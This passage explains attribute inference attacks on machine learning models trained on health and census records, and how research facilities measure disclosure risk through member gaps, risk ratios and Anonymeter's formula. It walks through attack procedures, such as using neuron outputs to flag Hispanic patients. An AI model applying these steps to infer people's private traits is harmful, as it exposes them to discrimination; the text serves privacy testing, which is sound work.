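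The confidence scores below are invented. The published ones are inconsistent with the training data. The politician's blood pressure is "slightly high" in that data but "high" in the response with the top score.

| Weight | Low | Slightly high | High | Very high | Extremely high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 51% | 53% | 54% | 55% | 56% |
| Normal | 52% | 57% | 55% | 56% | 57% |
| Overweight | 53% | 94% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
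| Obese | 54% | 56% | 57% | 58% | 59% |

One version has the highest score, 94%, so the attacker concludes that the politician is overweight and has slightly high blood pressure. If two versions had tied for the top score, the attack would have returned "don't know". Ties are common with decision trees because a tree that never splits on blood pressure gives the same score for all five categories.

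*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes AI-SDC, a free software package that includes this procedure and lets staff attack a model before they release it. Its version also returns "don't know" when the top score is below a cutoff set by the user.

The peak at 94% exists because the model has fitted this one patient. DARE UK suggests choosing different model settings and training on many more people, so that several share the politician's characteristics. The procedure fails without such a peak, as it does for the hospital's heart-disease formula, in which a higher blood pressure always means a higher risk. For the 62-year-old smoker who weighs 88 kilos, the probability of heart disease is 45% at a blood pressure of 118, 60% at 150 and 69% at 170. An attacker who looks for the highest confidence in "heart disease"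 will pick the highest blood pressure on the list for every patient who has the disease.

For a continuous value, the software tries evenly spaced values, for example 100 blood pressures, and notes which of them share the top score. If these form one unbroken range, the attack returns that range, and otherwise it returns "don't know". The staff running the test know the true value, and count the answer as correct if the whole range lies within 10% of it. For a patient with a blood pressure of 150, the range must fall between 135 and 165, so 143 to 158 passes and 130 to 158 fails. Smith and colleagues took the 10% margin from the rules that statistical offices commonly use when they withhold cells from tables.

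Getting within a fixed percentage of the true value is easier for some measurements than for others. Nearly everyone's blood sodium is close to 140, so almost any sensible guess is within 10%. But for a patient who spent two nights in hospital, a range counts only if it lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The software therefore reports the attribute risk ratio, which is the share of correct answers among training records divided by the share among held-out records.

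### Adding what is common in the population

Picking the value that gives the highest confidence ignores how common each value is. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares several attacks that differ mainly in how they handle this. Suppose the attacker knows that the 62-year-old has heart disease and that a quarter of similar patients smoke, but not whether this one does. The hospital's formula gives a 60% probability of heart disease if the patient smokes and 43% if not.

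The oldest of these attacks, which Fredrikson and colleagues used in 2014 against a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, uses only the predicted label. For each possible value of the missing attribute, it multiplies the share of people with that value by the rate at which the model predicts the resulting label for patients with the same true label. Suppose a patient has heart disease, 25% of people smoke, and the model correctly labels 80% of patients with the disease. If the model labels the "smoker" version of the patient's record "heart disease" and the "non-smoker" version "no heart disease", the scores are 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 and 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, so the attack guesses that the patient smokes.

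Yeom and colleagues' attack runs a membership test on each version of the record and picks the most common value among the versions that pass. Their test uses the average training loss as its threshold. If that average is 0.60, the "smoker" version passes with a loss of 0.51 and the "non-smoker" version fails with 0.84.

Jayaraman and Evans simplified this attack by dropping the membership test and choosing the value for which the model assigns the highest confidence to the true label. They also tried a weighted version, which multiplies that confidence by the probability of the value given everything else the attacker knows about the person.

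| Attack | Smoker | Non-smoker | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson and colleagues | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 | smoker |
| Yeom and colleagues | loss 0.51, passes | loss 0.84, fails | smoker |
| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.43 | smoker |
| Weighted confidence | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 | 0.75 × 0.43 = 0.32 | non-smoker |

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the weighted attack is Bayes' rule. It gives a probability of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.32), or 32%, that the patient smokes, up from 25% without the diagnosis. The attacker could have made the same inference from any good study of smoking and heart disease. To learn more, the attacker needs a model whose predictions for this patient differ from its predictions for similar people outside the training data.

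Mehnaz and colleagues designed an attack that needs no population data. The attacker queries the model with versions of a record that each contain a different candidate for the missing value. If only one version gets the correct label, the attacker picks it. If every version does, the attacker picks the one with the highest confidence. If none does, the attacker picks the one with the lowest confidence. A related attack uses only labels. The attacker finds the people for whom only one version gets the correct label, treats their inferred values as true, and trains a new model on them to predict the missing value for everyone else. *Robust Privacy* (2026) also uses a label-only attack, and tests a defence that widens the range of values compatible with the label the attacker sees.

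### Reading neurons and explanations

Jayaraman and Evans also developed an attack on neural networks that needs full access, and used it to look for hospital patients of Hispanic ethnicity. A neural network consists of many small calculating units, called neurons, each of which outputs a number for every record. The attacker

1. takes some complete records of other people and changes the ethnicity of everyone who is not Hispanic to "Hispanic";
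2. runs all the records through the model and finds the ten neurons whose outputs best separate the truly Hispanic patients from the altered records;
3. runs the target's record through the model with ethnicity set to "Hispanic", and averages the outputs of these ten neurons, giving more weight to the better ones;
4. flags the person as Hispanic if the average passes a cutoff.

The signal from each neuron is modest. The best one had a correlation of 0.39 with ethnicity, where 1 would be a perfect match.

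Some researchers use "attribute inference" for a different attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model and no value is missing from the record. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts features such as eye color from profile pictures. An attacker who has a person's picture uses the model's internal representation of it to predict the person's ethnicity. The attack relies on what the model has learned about faces in general, so the person need not have been in the training data.

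Developers sometimes give users an explanation with each prediction, such as a list of how much each input contributed. The survey *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) describes work by Duddu and Boutet, who inferred race and sex from such explanations. On four datasets and four types of model, the attack worked better with the explanations alone than with the predictions alone. It worked even when the developers had removed race and sex from the data, because other variables are related to them. The survey therefore recommends comparing any such attack with what an attacker could guess from those variables and from how common each value is.

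### Does the model add anything to a good guess?

Statisticians have filled in missing survey answers since the 1970s, which is called imputation. The simplest method inserts the average or most common value. The US census copies the answer from a similar record. Better methods estimate how likely each value is given the person's other answers and choose the most likely one. For the 62-year-old, imputation gives "non-smoker", which would be right for three quarters of similar patients.

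Attribute inference has the same aim, but the attacker also has a model. Jayaraman and Evans point out that earlier experiments did not show how much attackers learned from the model and how much they could have guessed without it. To measure the difference, they built two datasets and trained a neural network on 50,000 records from each. One dataset has 925,128 patients from 441 Texas hospitals, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The other has about 1.7 million people from the 2019 US census, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year. Jayaraman and Evans then tried to infer one missing value at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

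| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Hospitals: gender | Hospitals: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value for everyone | 52 | 78 | 62 | 72 |
| Imputation | 59 | 82 | 66 | 72 |
| Yeom and colleagues | 57 | 65 | 57 | 58 |
| Confidence | 63 | 6 | 62 | 64 |
| Mehnaz and colleagues | 63 | 6 | 59 | 60 |
| Weighted confidence | 64 | 83 | 68 | 74 |

For race and ethnicity, the three attacks that ignore the person's other characteristics did much worse than guessing the most common value for everyone. Only the weighted attack, which includes imputation as one of its two factors, beat imputation in all four columns, by one to five percentage points. In Jayaraman and Evans's formulas, this attack also uses the true label, which imputation does not, so the label may account for some of the gain.

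Average accuracy is a poor measure of harm because an attacker may care only about finding a few people with a particular value. Jayaraman and Evans took 10,000 people from the training data, had each attack rank them, and checked how many of the top 100 had the value. In the hospital data they looked for Hispanic patients, who make up 28% of the records, and in the census data for Asian people, who make up 6%. They also varied how many complete records from the same population the attacker had. The table shows each attack's precision as a percentage.

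| Method | Hospitals: 5,000 known records | 500 | 50 | Census: 5,000 known records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Query access | 28 | 28 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Query access and imputation | 60 | 42 | 33 | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| Full access | 49 | 52 | 47 | 85 | 82 | 67 |
| Full access and imputation | 64 | 51 | 50 | 87 | 85 | 73 |

In Jayaraman and Evans's experiments, query access alone was no better than picking people at random. When they used a decision tree to combine it with imputation, the tree relied almost entirely on the imputation score. Full access to the model helped a lot when the attacker had few records. With 500 hospital records, the neuron attack, which uses full access, found 52 Hispanic patients in its top 100, while imputation found 39. With 5,000 records, imputation did better than the neuron attack, and combining the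 two improved the results by no more than the margin of error.

The advantage of full access is hard to measure from these results because imputation did worse with more data. In the census data, it found 55 people with 50 known records but only 25 with 500. A good method should not decline this way, so the neural network that Jayaraman and Evans used for imputation probably worked badly on small samples. A simpler method might have reduced the advantage. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026), a survey of attacks on artificial records generated from real ones, makes the general point that any improvement in imputation also improves the attack.

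The number of records an attacker could get depends on the subject. Texas publishes the hospital records used in this experiment, so 5,000 would be easy to find, but there may be no public data for patients with a rare disease. The attacker's records can also be unrepresentative. With 5,000 records from the 266 hospitals with the fewest patients, where Hispanic patients are less common, imputation fell to 44%, while the neuron attack stayed at 49%.

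Jayaraman and Evans then tested whether the neuron attack exposes individual training records. In the hospital data, they found about 39 Hispanic patients per run whom imputation missed and the neuron attack flagged with high confidence. After they removed these patients from the training data and retrained the model, the attack still exposed about 23 of them and newly exposed 11 others. Next they trained with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the model, at the fairly strict setting of epsilon = 1. The neuron attack's precision remained at 49% in the hospital data and rose slightly in the census data, from 85% to 88%. Its precision was similar for people outside the training data, at 48% and 89%.

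These tests show that the attack uses patterns the model has learned about the population. Jayaraman and Evans still count this as a privacy risk when those patterns are not public, and note that people cannot protect themselves from it by withholding their records.

### Why a membership test struggles with near neighbours

Membership inference can work well on a model that resists attribute inference. Zhao and colleagues explain that a standard membership test compares training records with other people's records, which usually differ in many ways, whereas an attribute inference attacker has to pick out the true record from copies that differ from it in only one or a few values.

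Attribute inference provably depends on strong membership inference, a harder form of membership inference in which the attacker must tell members from their near neighbours. Someone with an attribute inference attack that works better on members than on non-members could use it to test whether a record is a member. They would hide one of the record's values, run the attack, and declare the record a member if the attack restores the value. This test can tell members from their near neighbours, so where no such test works, no attribute inference attack can have a real advantage either. The proof assumes that the neighbours are about as plausible as the original record, because an implausible neighbour, such as a 12-year-old widow, would be easy to reject without a model.

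One study tested five membership attacks on shopping records, records of places people had visited, and photographs reduced to 50 numbers. Each record of visits has 467 yes/no entries. The attacks could hardly distinguish a training record from non-members that differed from it in one to three entries. At ten differences, the loss-threshold attack scored a training record higher than a non-member about 70% of the time.

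Zhao and colleagues hid 15 entries in each shopping or location record and tried to restore them with three attacks. Each record had 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible versions. The largest difference in success between members and non-members was 0.7 percentage points. Hiding only one entry gave slightly better results. More overfitting hardly changed attack success.

The attacks did better at the easier task of getting close to the true values, where success meant getting at least eight of the 15 entries right. The difference in success rate between members and non-members reached 16 percentage points. It grew with overfitting, from 3 points to 12 as models were trained on fewer shopping records. But tossing a coin for each entry would get at least eight right about half the time, so a success discloses little about any one person.

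Yeom and colleagues found that attribute inference can succeed, with success rates up to 50 percentage points higher for members than for non-members on one dataset. Zhao and colleagues explain the disagreement by the type of label, since their own models sort records into categories while Yeom and colleagues' models predict a number. If a model predicts hospital bills and the attacker knows that a patient's bill was $18,342, perhaps only one candidate for the missing value gives a prediction near that figure. If the model instead predicts a diagnosis, many candidates could fit "heart disease".

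The result also depends on how many attributes each record has. Changing one entry out of 467 barely alters a record, so the model's answer is likely to stay the same. The hospital in DARE UK's scenario records only six facts about each patient, so changing blood pressure from "slightly high" to "extremely high" alters the record much more, and a model trained on 200 patients might give a very different answer. Zhao and colleagues' experiments are therefore weaker evidence about small medical tables than about long lists of purchases.

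### Newer attacks and better comparisons

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object to how Jayaraman and Evans used imputation. Mehnaz had also proposed one of the attacks that imputation outperformed. They argue that a realistic attacker does not have a sample that matches the private training data, so the fair comparison is with imputation from imperfect data. On an older set of US census records, in which 52% of people had the sensitive value, they gave the imputer samples in which only 10% or 20% had it. Even with a sample of 5,000 people, imputation then did worse than the attacks that need no population data, which got about 70% of answers right.

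A sample that far off severely handicaps imputation, since an attacker can often look up roughly how common a value is. The test of smaller errors is more convincing. Its sample had the correct overall relationship between the sensitive value and the label but lacked the differences between occupations. The attacks beat imputation in three of the five most exposed occupations.

Their main contribution is a way of finding the people for whom an attack works best. Suppose the attacker wants to know who is married, and the model predicts whether people have a high income. If married people in some group are much more likely to have a high income, the model will have learned this, and its confidence will change when the attacker switches "married" to "single". The attacker

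1. queries the model twice for each person, once as married and once as single;
2. plots the two confidence scores against each other and fits one line through the people with high incomes and another through those with low incomes;
3. measures the angle between the lines in each group, such as each state or occupation;
4. attacks only the groups with the widest angles.

In the older census data, the label-only attack was 71% accurate overall and 82% accurate for the tenth of people in the most exposed occupations. For that tenth, imputation was also 82% accurate with well-matched data, but 65% accurate with mismatched data. When Kabir and colleagues chose the tenth by four characteristics instead of one, the attack reached 87% and well-matched imputation 78%. In the Texas hospital data, sex was inferred with 100% accuracy for the most exposed 1% of people, compared with 78% for well-matched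 imputation. The model need not have memorised their records, because some admission diagnoses apply only to one sex.

The method looks for strong relationships between the sensitive value and the label, so it should work about as well on people from the same groups who were never in the training data. This adds to the evidence that models reveal population patterns. Kabir and colleagues propose a defence that removes some of these patterns, in which the developer drops records until the relationship is equally strong in every group. In their census experiment, this lowered the attack's accuracy in the most exposed state from 74% to 63%.

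Francis and Wagner (2025) take the opposite view of imputation in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, a paper on anonymised tables. Their baseline is the best prediction anyone could make from all the original data except the target's own record. They do not claim that a real attacker has these data. They use the baseline to measure what someone could infer about a person without that person's record, because a weaker baseline would count ordinary statistics as a breach. Suppose an attack always answers "male" when guessing a construction worker's sex and is right 98% of the time. It looks alarming next to a naive method that is right 50% of the time, though it has revealed nothing about any particular worker.

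A data holder can use Kabir and colleagues' baseline to judge whether a release would help a poorly informed attacker, and Francis and Wagner's to judge whether it would expose the people in the data more than leaving them out would. A hospital that releases a model trained on a rare disease may need both, because the model could be the only good source on how the disease relates to other characteristics.

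Researchers have also built the comparison into their experiments. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) runs the same attack on synthetic records and on an independent sample of real ones, and counts the variables for which the attack works better with the synthetic records. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) tests models that fill gaps in series of measurements. It compares each one with a second model of the same design trained on other people's data. If the first model does better than the second on the records the first was trained on, it has probably memorised some of them.

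*A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) uses a simpler solution. Before producing the synthetic data, the experimenter replaces the target's secret value with a random one. The person's age, education and country then reveal nothing about it, so any success above chance must come from the effect of the target's own record on the released data. However, a random value can make the record unusual, for instance by giving a high income to someone whose other characteristics suggest a low one. Unusual records tend to be easier to attack, so this test may overstate the risk for ordinary people.

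## The gap between members and non-members as the test of disclosure

One definition of disclosure for research facilities is based on a comparison like those researchers now build into their experiments. Staff run an attack on people whose records trained the model and on similar people whose records did not, and check whether it works better on the first group. DARE UK regards a model as potentially disclosive when its predictions show "a discernible difference" in accuracy between the two groups. This difference is called the member gap.

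### The argument for the definition

DARE UK gives its reasons in a few sentences. Applied to the hospital's heart-disease model, the full argument has six steps.

1. A useful model captures how people's characteristics go together. The hospital's formula would be worthless if heart disease had no connection with age, weight, blood pressure or smoking.
2. Anyone who can query the model can use these connections to guess a missing value, such as whether a person with heart disease smokes.
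3. The guesses beat chance for people in general, including people who have never been to the hospital.
4. If every such guess counted as a disclosure, no useful model could leave the secure environment, and neither could a table showing that smokers have more heart disease.
5. Staff should therefore ask what changes for patients because their own records trained the model. The accuracy of the guesses for similar people outside the training data is an estimate of what it would have been for the patients if the hospital had left their records out.
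6. If the guesses are more accurate for the patients than for the outsiders, and chance does not explain the difference, the model has picked up something about the patients themselves.

Step 4 is a decision about what should count as disclosure, and it follows the practice of statistical offices. Someone whose insurer uses the model to guess that they smoke may disagree with that decision, whether or not they were ever a patient. Step 5 is a factual claim, and it does not hold if members and non-members differ in anything besides whether their records were used in training.

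Even when a clear gap shows that an attack works, DARE UK holds that the disclosure risk depends on the attribute being inferred. An attacker who gets slightly better at guessing patients' eye colour has probably done them no harm. DARE UK therefore wants researchers and staff to agree at the start of a project which attributes count as personal and whether the data cover groups who might face discrimination.

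The same paper's glossary describes attribute inference more loosely, as the risk that an attacker learns more about a missing value than "descriptions of the overall distribution of values in the dataset" would reveal. Because the baseline here is the overall distribution, an attack that identifies smokers better than the published smoking rate allows counts as a success, even if it works equally well on members and non-members.

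### What each baseline measures

Suppose an attacker uses the hospital's model to guess who smokes, and gets 870 of 1,000 training patients right. The table compares this invented result with three baselines.

| Baseline | Correct out of 1,000 | Attack's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest value ("non-smoker" for everyone) | 750 | 120 |
| Imputation from the patient's other details | 780 | 90 |
| The same attack on held-out patients | 820 | 50 |

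The attack's lead of 120 correct answers over guessing the most common value has three sources. Thirty come from ordinary statistics, since imputation gets them without the model. Another 40 come from relationships that the model has learned and the imputer has not, and these also help the attacker with non-members. The remaining 50 appear only for people whose records trained the model.

An attack's advantage over imputation measures what releasing the model gives an attacker who already has some population data. The advantage depends on how good those data are, which is why researchers disagree about the right imputer. Comparing members with held-out non-members avoids that dispute because the attacker, the model and the method are the same for both groups.

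Yeom and colleagues considered both kinds of baseline when they formalised attribute inference. Their alternative definition compares the attack with an ideal guesser who has perfect statistics about the population but no model. They objected that a more accurate model could raise the attack's score even if it was equally accurate for everyone, so the score would not isolate the risk to people in the training data. The objection is sound for any real imputer, which may capture less about the population than a good model does. But an ideal guesser would already know every general relationship, so a model could improve on its guesses only for people in the training data. Nobody has such a guesser, and held-out records are much easier to get.

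Comparing members with held-out records can make a model look safe when the attack is useless, because a useless attack does equally badly on both groups and the member gap is zero. An attacker who tossed a coin for each patient, for example, would get about 500 right in each group. A zero gap is informative only if the attack also beats a simple guess. DARE UK therefore compared its attack's results with those from guessing the most common value, as well as with its results on held-out records.

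### Membership and attribute advantage

For membership inference, Yeom and colleagues measure success by the attacker's advantage:

membership advantage = 2 × (probability of winning the game) − 1

A coin-tosser wins half the time and has an advantage of 0, while an attacker who always wins has an advantage of 1. Half the records in the game are members, so the probability of winning is half the true positive rate plus half of (1 − false positive rate). Substituting this into the formula gives

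membership advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

An attacker who flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members guesses correctly 60% of the time and has an advantage of 0.2. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) gives an example in which the attacker flags all 100 members but also 30 of 100 non-members, for an advantage of 0.7. Its experiments used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

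The attribute version compares correct guesses:

attribute advantage = P(correct guess, training record) − P(correct guess, record from the population)

For the attack on smokers it is 0.87 − 0.82 = 0.05, which is the member gap written as a fraction.

Yeom and colleagues point out that an attacker who could recognise members could inflate this score by deliberately giving wrong answers for everyone else. The smoking attack would then score 870 against 0, although nobody's smoking status would be any more exposed. Yeom and colleagues keep the definition anyway, because only an attacker who can infer membership could do this, and that ability is itself a loss of privacy. Staff who test a model run a fixed attack on both groups, so the problem shouldn't arise.

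DARE UK's plain-language guide to its metrics defines advantage as the absolute difference between the two rates, so a negative result becomes positive. This makes sense for membership inference, because an attacker who is wrong more often than right can reverse every answer. For attribute inference, however, taking the absolute value hides which group the attack worked better on. If it worked better on held-out patients than on training patients, the held-out patients are probably easier to guess, and the tester should look for the reason.

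### Overfitting does not determine the gap

A model that overfits its training data does not necessarily have a large attribute gap. Suppose a model predicts hospital bills with errors whose standard deviation is $200 for training patients and $500 for everyone else. An attacker knows a patient's bill and wants to infer how many nights the patient stayed. The attacker queries the model with each possible number and picks the one whose predicted bill is closest to the real one. The guess is right when the model's error is smaller than half of what one night adds to the bill. If the errors are normally distributed around zero and each night adds $5,000, the guess is almost always right for both groups, so the gap is close to zero.

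| One night adds | Correct, training patients | Correct, other patients | Member gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| $500 | 79% | 38% | 41 points |
| $3,000 | 100% | 99.7% | 0.3 points |

The model is equally overfitted in all three rows. Yeom and colleagues call how much a value changes the prediction its "influence". They show that the gap vanishes as influence grows, however badly the model overfits, and that the risk to people in the training data is greatest when influence and overfitting are in balance.

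In the last row, the attacker learns almost everyone's length of stay, but the member gap is practically zero. By DARE UK's definition, this is not a disclosure about the training patients, because the same query works on people the model was never trained on. The definition does not address whether the query harms those people.

### A ratio with a threshold of 1

The software that staff use to test models reports the gap as the attribute risk ratio, the success rate among training records divided by the rate among held-out ones. DARE UK reads the result in three ranges:

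- At 0, the attack cannot make correct predictions for the attribute.
- Above 0 and up to 1, it can, but it does no better on training records, so the model reflects general characteristics of the data.
- Above 1, the model encodes something specific to its training records, and staff should consider it disclosive.

Smith and colleagues chose the threshold because any useful model contains some information that applies to everyone. They calculate a separate ratio for each attribute so that staff and researchers can discuss which attributes matter. They have since renamed the package SACRO-ML, and its documentation keeps the threshold and the reason for it. Version 2.0.1, from September 2026, still includes attribute inference attacks.

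A ratio doesn't show how many people are involved, and it is undefined when the attack gets nothing right among the held-out records, which can easily happen with a rare value. A threshold of exactly 1 also doesn't allow for chance. Even if a model has memorized nothing, the attack will do slightly better on the training group than on the held-out group about half the time. A tester who checks ten attributes of such a model and gets independent results would find all ten ratios at or below 1 only about once in a thousand tries.

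### The share of what was left to learn

Another version of the gap comes from research on synthetic data. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022) presents Anonymeter, a free tool that attacks such data in three ways. It tries to single out a person, for example by claiming that the original data contain exactly one man aged 65 in a certain postcode. It also tries to link two partial records that belong to the same person, and to infer a missing attribute. European data-protection regulators named these three risks in 2014 as the ones that anonymisation has to prevent (*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, 2025).

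Anonymeter makes three sets of guesses for each risk. It uses the synthetic data to attack the training records, uses them in the same way to attack held-out records, and then guesses at random. It combines the first two success rates in a formula:

R = (training rate − held-out rate) / (1 − held-out rate)

Giomi and colleagues give the example of an attack that is right on 90% of training records and 80% of held-out ones. The gap is 10 points, but even a perfect attack would score only 20 points above the held-out rate, so R = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. If the rates were 20% and 10%, the gap would still be 10 points, but R would be 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11.

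R can be read as the share of training records whose missing value the release gives away, assuming the attacker guesses the rest as well as they can for outsiders. The training rate is then R + (1 − R) × held-out rate, and solving for R gives the formula above. In the example, half the training records leak, but the gap is only 10 points because the attacker would have guessed 80% of those correctly anyway. This interpretation is consistent with experiments by Giomi and colleagues, in which the reported risk rose in proportion to the amount of leakage they planted in a dataset.

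Comparing the main attack with random guessing checks whether it works at all. If it does no better, Anonymeter's guidance is to exclude the result rather than report that there is no risk. This check is weak when one value is much more common than the others. If three quarters of patients are non-smokers, an attack that correctly classifies 60% of smokers and non-smokers does better than a coin toss but worse than labelling every patient a non-smoker. Comparing the attack with always guessing the most common value, as in DARE UK's experiments, is a stricter check.

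Giomi and colleagues also compare their approach, Anonymeter, with an earlier framework that measures how much less an attacker learns from the synthetic data than from the original. They object that this framework does not separate privacy violations from what any useful dataset would reveal. It also tests only a few records, usually unusual ones picked by hand, whereas Anonymeter attacks thousands chosen at random.

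### Small ratios, large ratios and chance

Two invented tests show how much these measures can disagree. Each has 1,000 training records and 1,000 held-out records.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among training records | 2 | 600 |
| Correct among held-out records | 1 | 500 |
| Attribute risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Member gap | 0.1 points | 10 points |
| Anonymeter's R | 0.001 | 0.20 |
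| Plausible range, training rate | 0.05–0.73% | 56.9–63.0% |
| Plausible range, held-out rate | 0.02–0.56% | 46.9–53.1% |

The attack in test A succeeded only three times, twice on training records and once on other records, so the ratio of 2 that makes this test look much worse could easily be due to chance. If the model has memorized nothing, each success is equally likely to fall in either group. Of the eight equally likely ways to assign three successes to the two groups, four put at least two in the training group, so a ratio of 2 or more would come up half the time.

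In test B the ratio is only 1.2, but the attack guesses correctly for 100 more members than non-members. The standard error of a gap between two groups of this size is about 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is about 4.5 standard errors and would occur by chance less than once in 250,000 tries. By Anonymeter's measure, the model exposes around 200 of the 1,000 training records, and the attacker would have guessed half of those correctly anyway.

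The ranges in the last two rows are 95% Wilson score intervals, the method Anonymeter uses. This method adds roughly two correct and two wrong guesses to the count before calculating the rate. An attack that failed all 1,000 attempts so gets a small positive rate instead of zero, because the next attempt might succeed. In test A the two ranges overlap almost completely, and in test B they are far apart.

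The ratio is more useful for rare values. Suppose an attack identifies 20 people with HIV in the training group and 5 in the held-out group, again out of 1,000 each. The gap of 1.5 points and the R of 0.015 both look negligible, but the attack succeeds four times as often on the training group. By chance alone, the training group would have 20 or more of the 25 successes only about once in 500 tries. Staff can work out any of these measures from a report that gives the two counts, but not from one that gives only the ratio.

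Whether a gap is "discernible" under DARE UK's definition also depends on how many records are tested. If an attack is right about half the time, random variation will often produce gaps of up to about 14 points with 100 records in each group, 4 points with 1,000 and 1.4 points with 10,000. A facility that tests too few records may miss a real gap and pass the model. DARE UK makes a similar calculation for membership attacks, scoring them by how often they rank a training record above a held-out one. An attack that guesses at random would score 50% on average, but with 100 records in each group it could score from 38% to 62%.

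Very large tests have the opposite problem. With a million records in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, but staff still have to decide whether 2,000 additional correct guesses matter, which a significance test doesn't measure.

### Results on hospital deaths

DARE UK tried its attribute attack on health records that researchers use to predict whether patients will die in hospital. The target model was a random forest. The 10% margin applied to measurements such as blood test results, but for categories the attack had to find the exact value.

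For some measurements but not others, the attack succeeded on a clearly larger share of training patients than of held-out patients. Results for the categories were also mixed, with a ratio above 1 for high blood pressure and below 1 for coronary heart disease without a heart attack. DARE UK also measured how much the attack, when it made a prediction, improved on guessing the most common value, and concluded that attribute inference can seriously threaten some models.

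The ratio below 1 probably reflects chance or a difference between the two groups, since it is hard to see how training on patients' records could make those patients harder to attack than non-members. Ratios about as far above 1 might have the same cause. DARE UK calls the excess significant for some measurements but does not describe a statistical test, so its results are better evidence that gaps occur than of how large they are.

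DARE UK found more support in a follow-up. It varied the settings of the random forest, recorded whether each resulting model's ratio was above 1, and trained decision trees to predict this from the settings. The predictions were 87% to 99% accurate, depending on the attribute, and the number of trees in the forest and their maximum depth had a strong influence. The predictions could not have been this accurate if chance alone had determined which ratios were above 1. However, some of the accuracy could come from a lucky division of patients into training and held-out groups if many of the models used the same division, because it would have pushed all their ratios in the same direction.

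### Which records to hold out

The test works only if the held-out patients resemble the training patients in everything except whether their data was used for training. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the patients at random before the researchers see any data. DARE UK recommends that staff set aside part of the data and never give it to the research team. It leaves open whether staff should choose these records at random and whether they should make a new choice for each project.

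If the facility always sets aside the same patients, no study benefits from their records. If it chooses again each time, a patient outside the training data of one model may be in the training data of another, and someone with both models could compare them.

Holding out records is a bigger problem when there are few of them. If a hospital has 200 patients with a rare disease and keeps back 50, the researchers lose a quarter of their training data. Comparing the other 150 patients with those 50 is also a weak test, because chance can easily produce a gap of 16 points. DARE UK suggests investigating whether synthetic records could stand in for real ones. But if the synthetic patients differ from the real ones, the tester can't tell whether a gap comes from training or from that difference.

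The same problem arises when staff keep more of their records for training by testing on patients from another hospital or another year. Suppose 75% of the training patients are non-smokers, but only 60% of the held-out patients from another hospital are. An attack that answers "non-smoker" for everyone would be 15 points more accurate on the training patients, even if the model had memorized nothing about them. If the proportions were reversed, a real gap of 15 points could disappear.

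Records from a later year can mislead in the same way, for instance if the hospital has changed how it measures blood pressure. Developers have good reason to test a model's accuracy on later patients, since the model will be used on them. DARE UK also asks staff to check accuracy on the set-aside data, and treats a result worse than the researchers reported as a sign of overfitting. If those data come from another year, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the patients have changed.

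A tester who cannot choose the members and non-members can check how different the two groups are by guessing the most common value for everyone. If that guess is right for 75% of one group and 60% of the other, the groups differ even without a model. A better check is to train a second model on patients from neither group and run the same attack with it. Any gap that remains between the groups cannot come from training on these patients.

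Health data often have a row for each visit. If staff divide the rows at random, some patients will end up in both the training data and the held-out data. Suppose an attack is right for 60% of people in the training data and 50% of people outside it, and 400 of the 1,000 held-out visits belong to patients whose other visits were used to train the model. If the attack does as well on those 400 visits as on the training data, its held-out success rises to 54%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. DARE UK therefore tells staff to hold out all of a patient's rows together. To do this, they need to know how the researchers will turn the raw data into rows.

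Holding out whole individuals can still understate disclosure when the records of different people depend on each other. A model trained on a woman's genetic data may reveal something about her sister. If the sister is in the held-out group, the attack does better on that group and the gap shrinks, even though both women are exposed. Evaluators can keep each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the held-out group. The gap then measures what the model reveals about families in the training data, and the effect on relatives outside it needs a separate test.

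Dependence between records also makes a gap look more certain than it is. Anonymeter assumes that the records are independent and that each belongs to a different person. Suppose the 1,000 records in each group of test B came from 200 families of five, and the attack always succeeded or failed on a whole family together. Each group would then have only 200 independent results, and a gap of 10 points would arise by chance about once in 45 tries.

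In a table with only six facts per patient, many different people will have identical records. Deleting held-out records that match a training record creates a false gap between training and held-out patients. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 held-out patients match someone in the training data. They are typical patients, and the attack is right for 90% of them and 60% of the others, or 69% overall. If staff delete the matches, the held-out rate falls to 60%. The training group still includes its own typical patients and stays at 69%, so a gap of 9 points appears even if the model has memorised nobody.

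Yeom and colleagues define membership advantage by drawing the non-member from the whole population, accepting that it will occasionally coincide with a training record. If they excluded these coincidences, an attacker could do better than chance without the model, by recognizing records common enough to be in almost any training set.

For most attacks, the held-out group can be smaller than the training group, because the tester compares percentages. Singling out is an exception. Giomi and colleagues explain that the success of guesses about unique people depends strongly on how many people there are, so a smaller held-out group yields fewer successes whether or not anything has leaked. Anonymeter therefore estimates how many guesses would have succeeded in a held-out group as large as the training group, and uses that estimate in the formula.

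### What a gap near zero can hide

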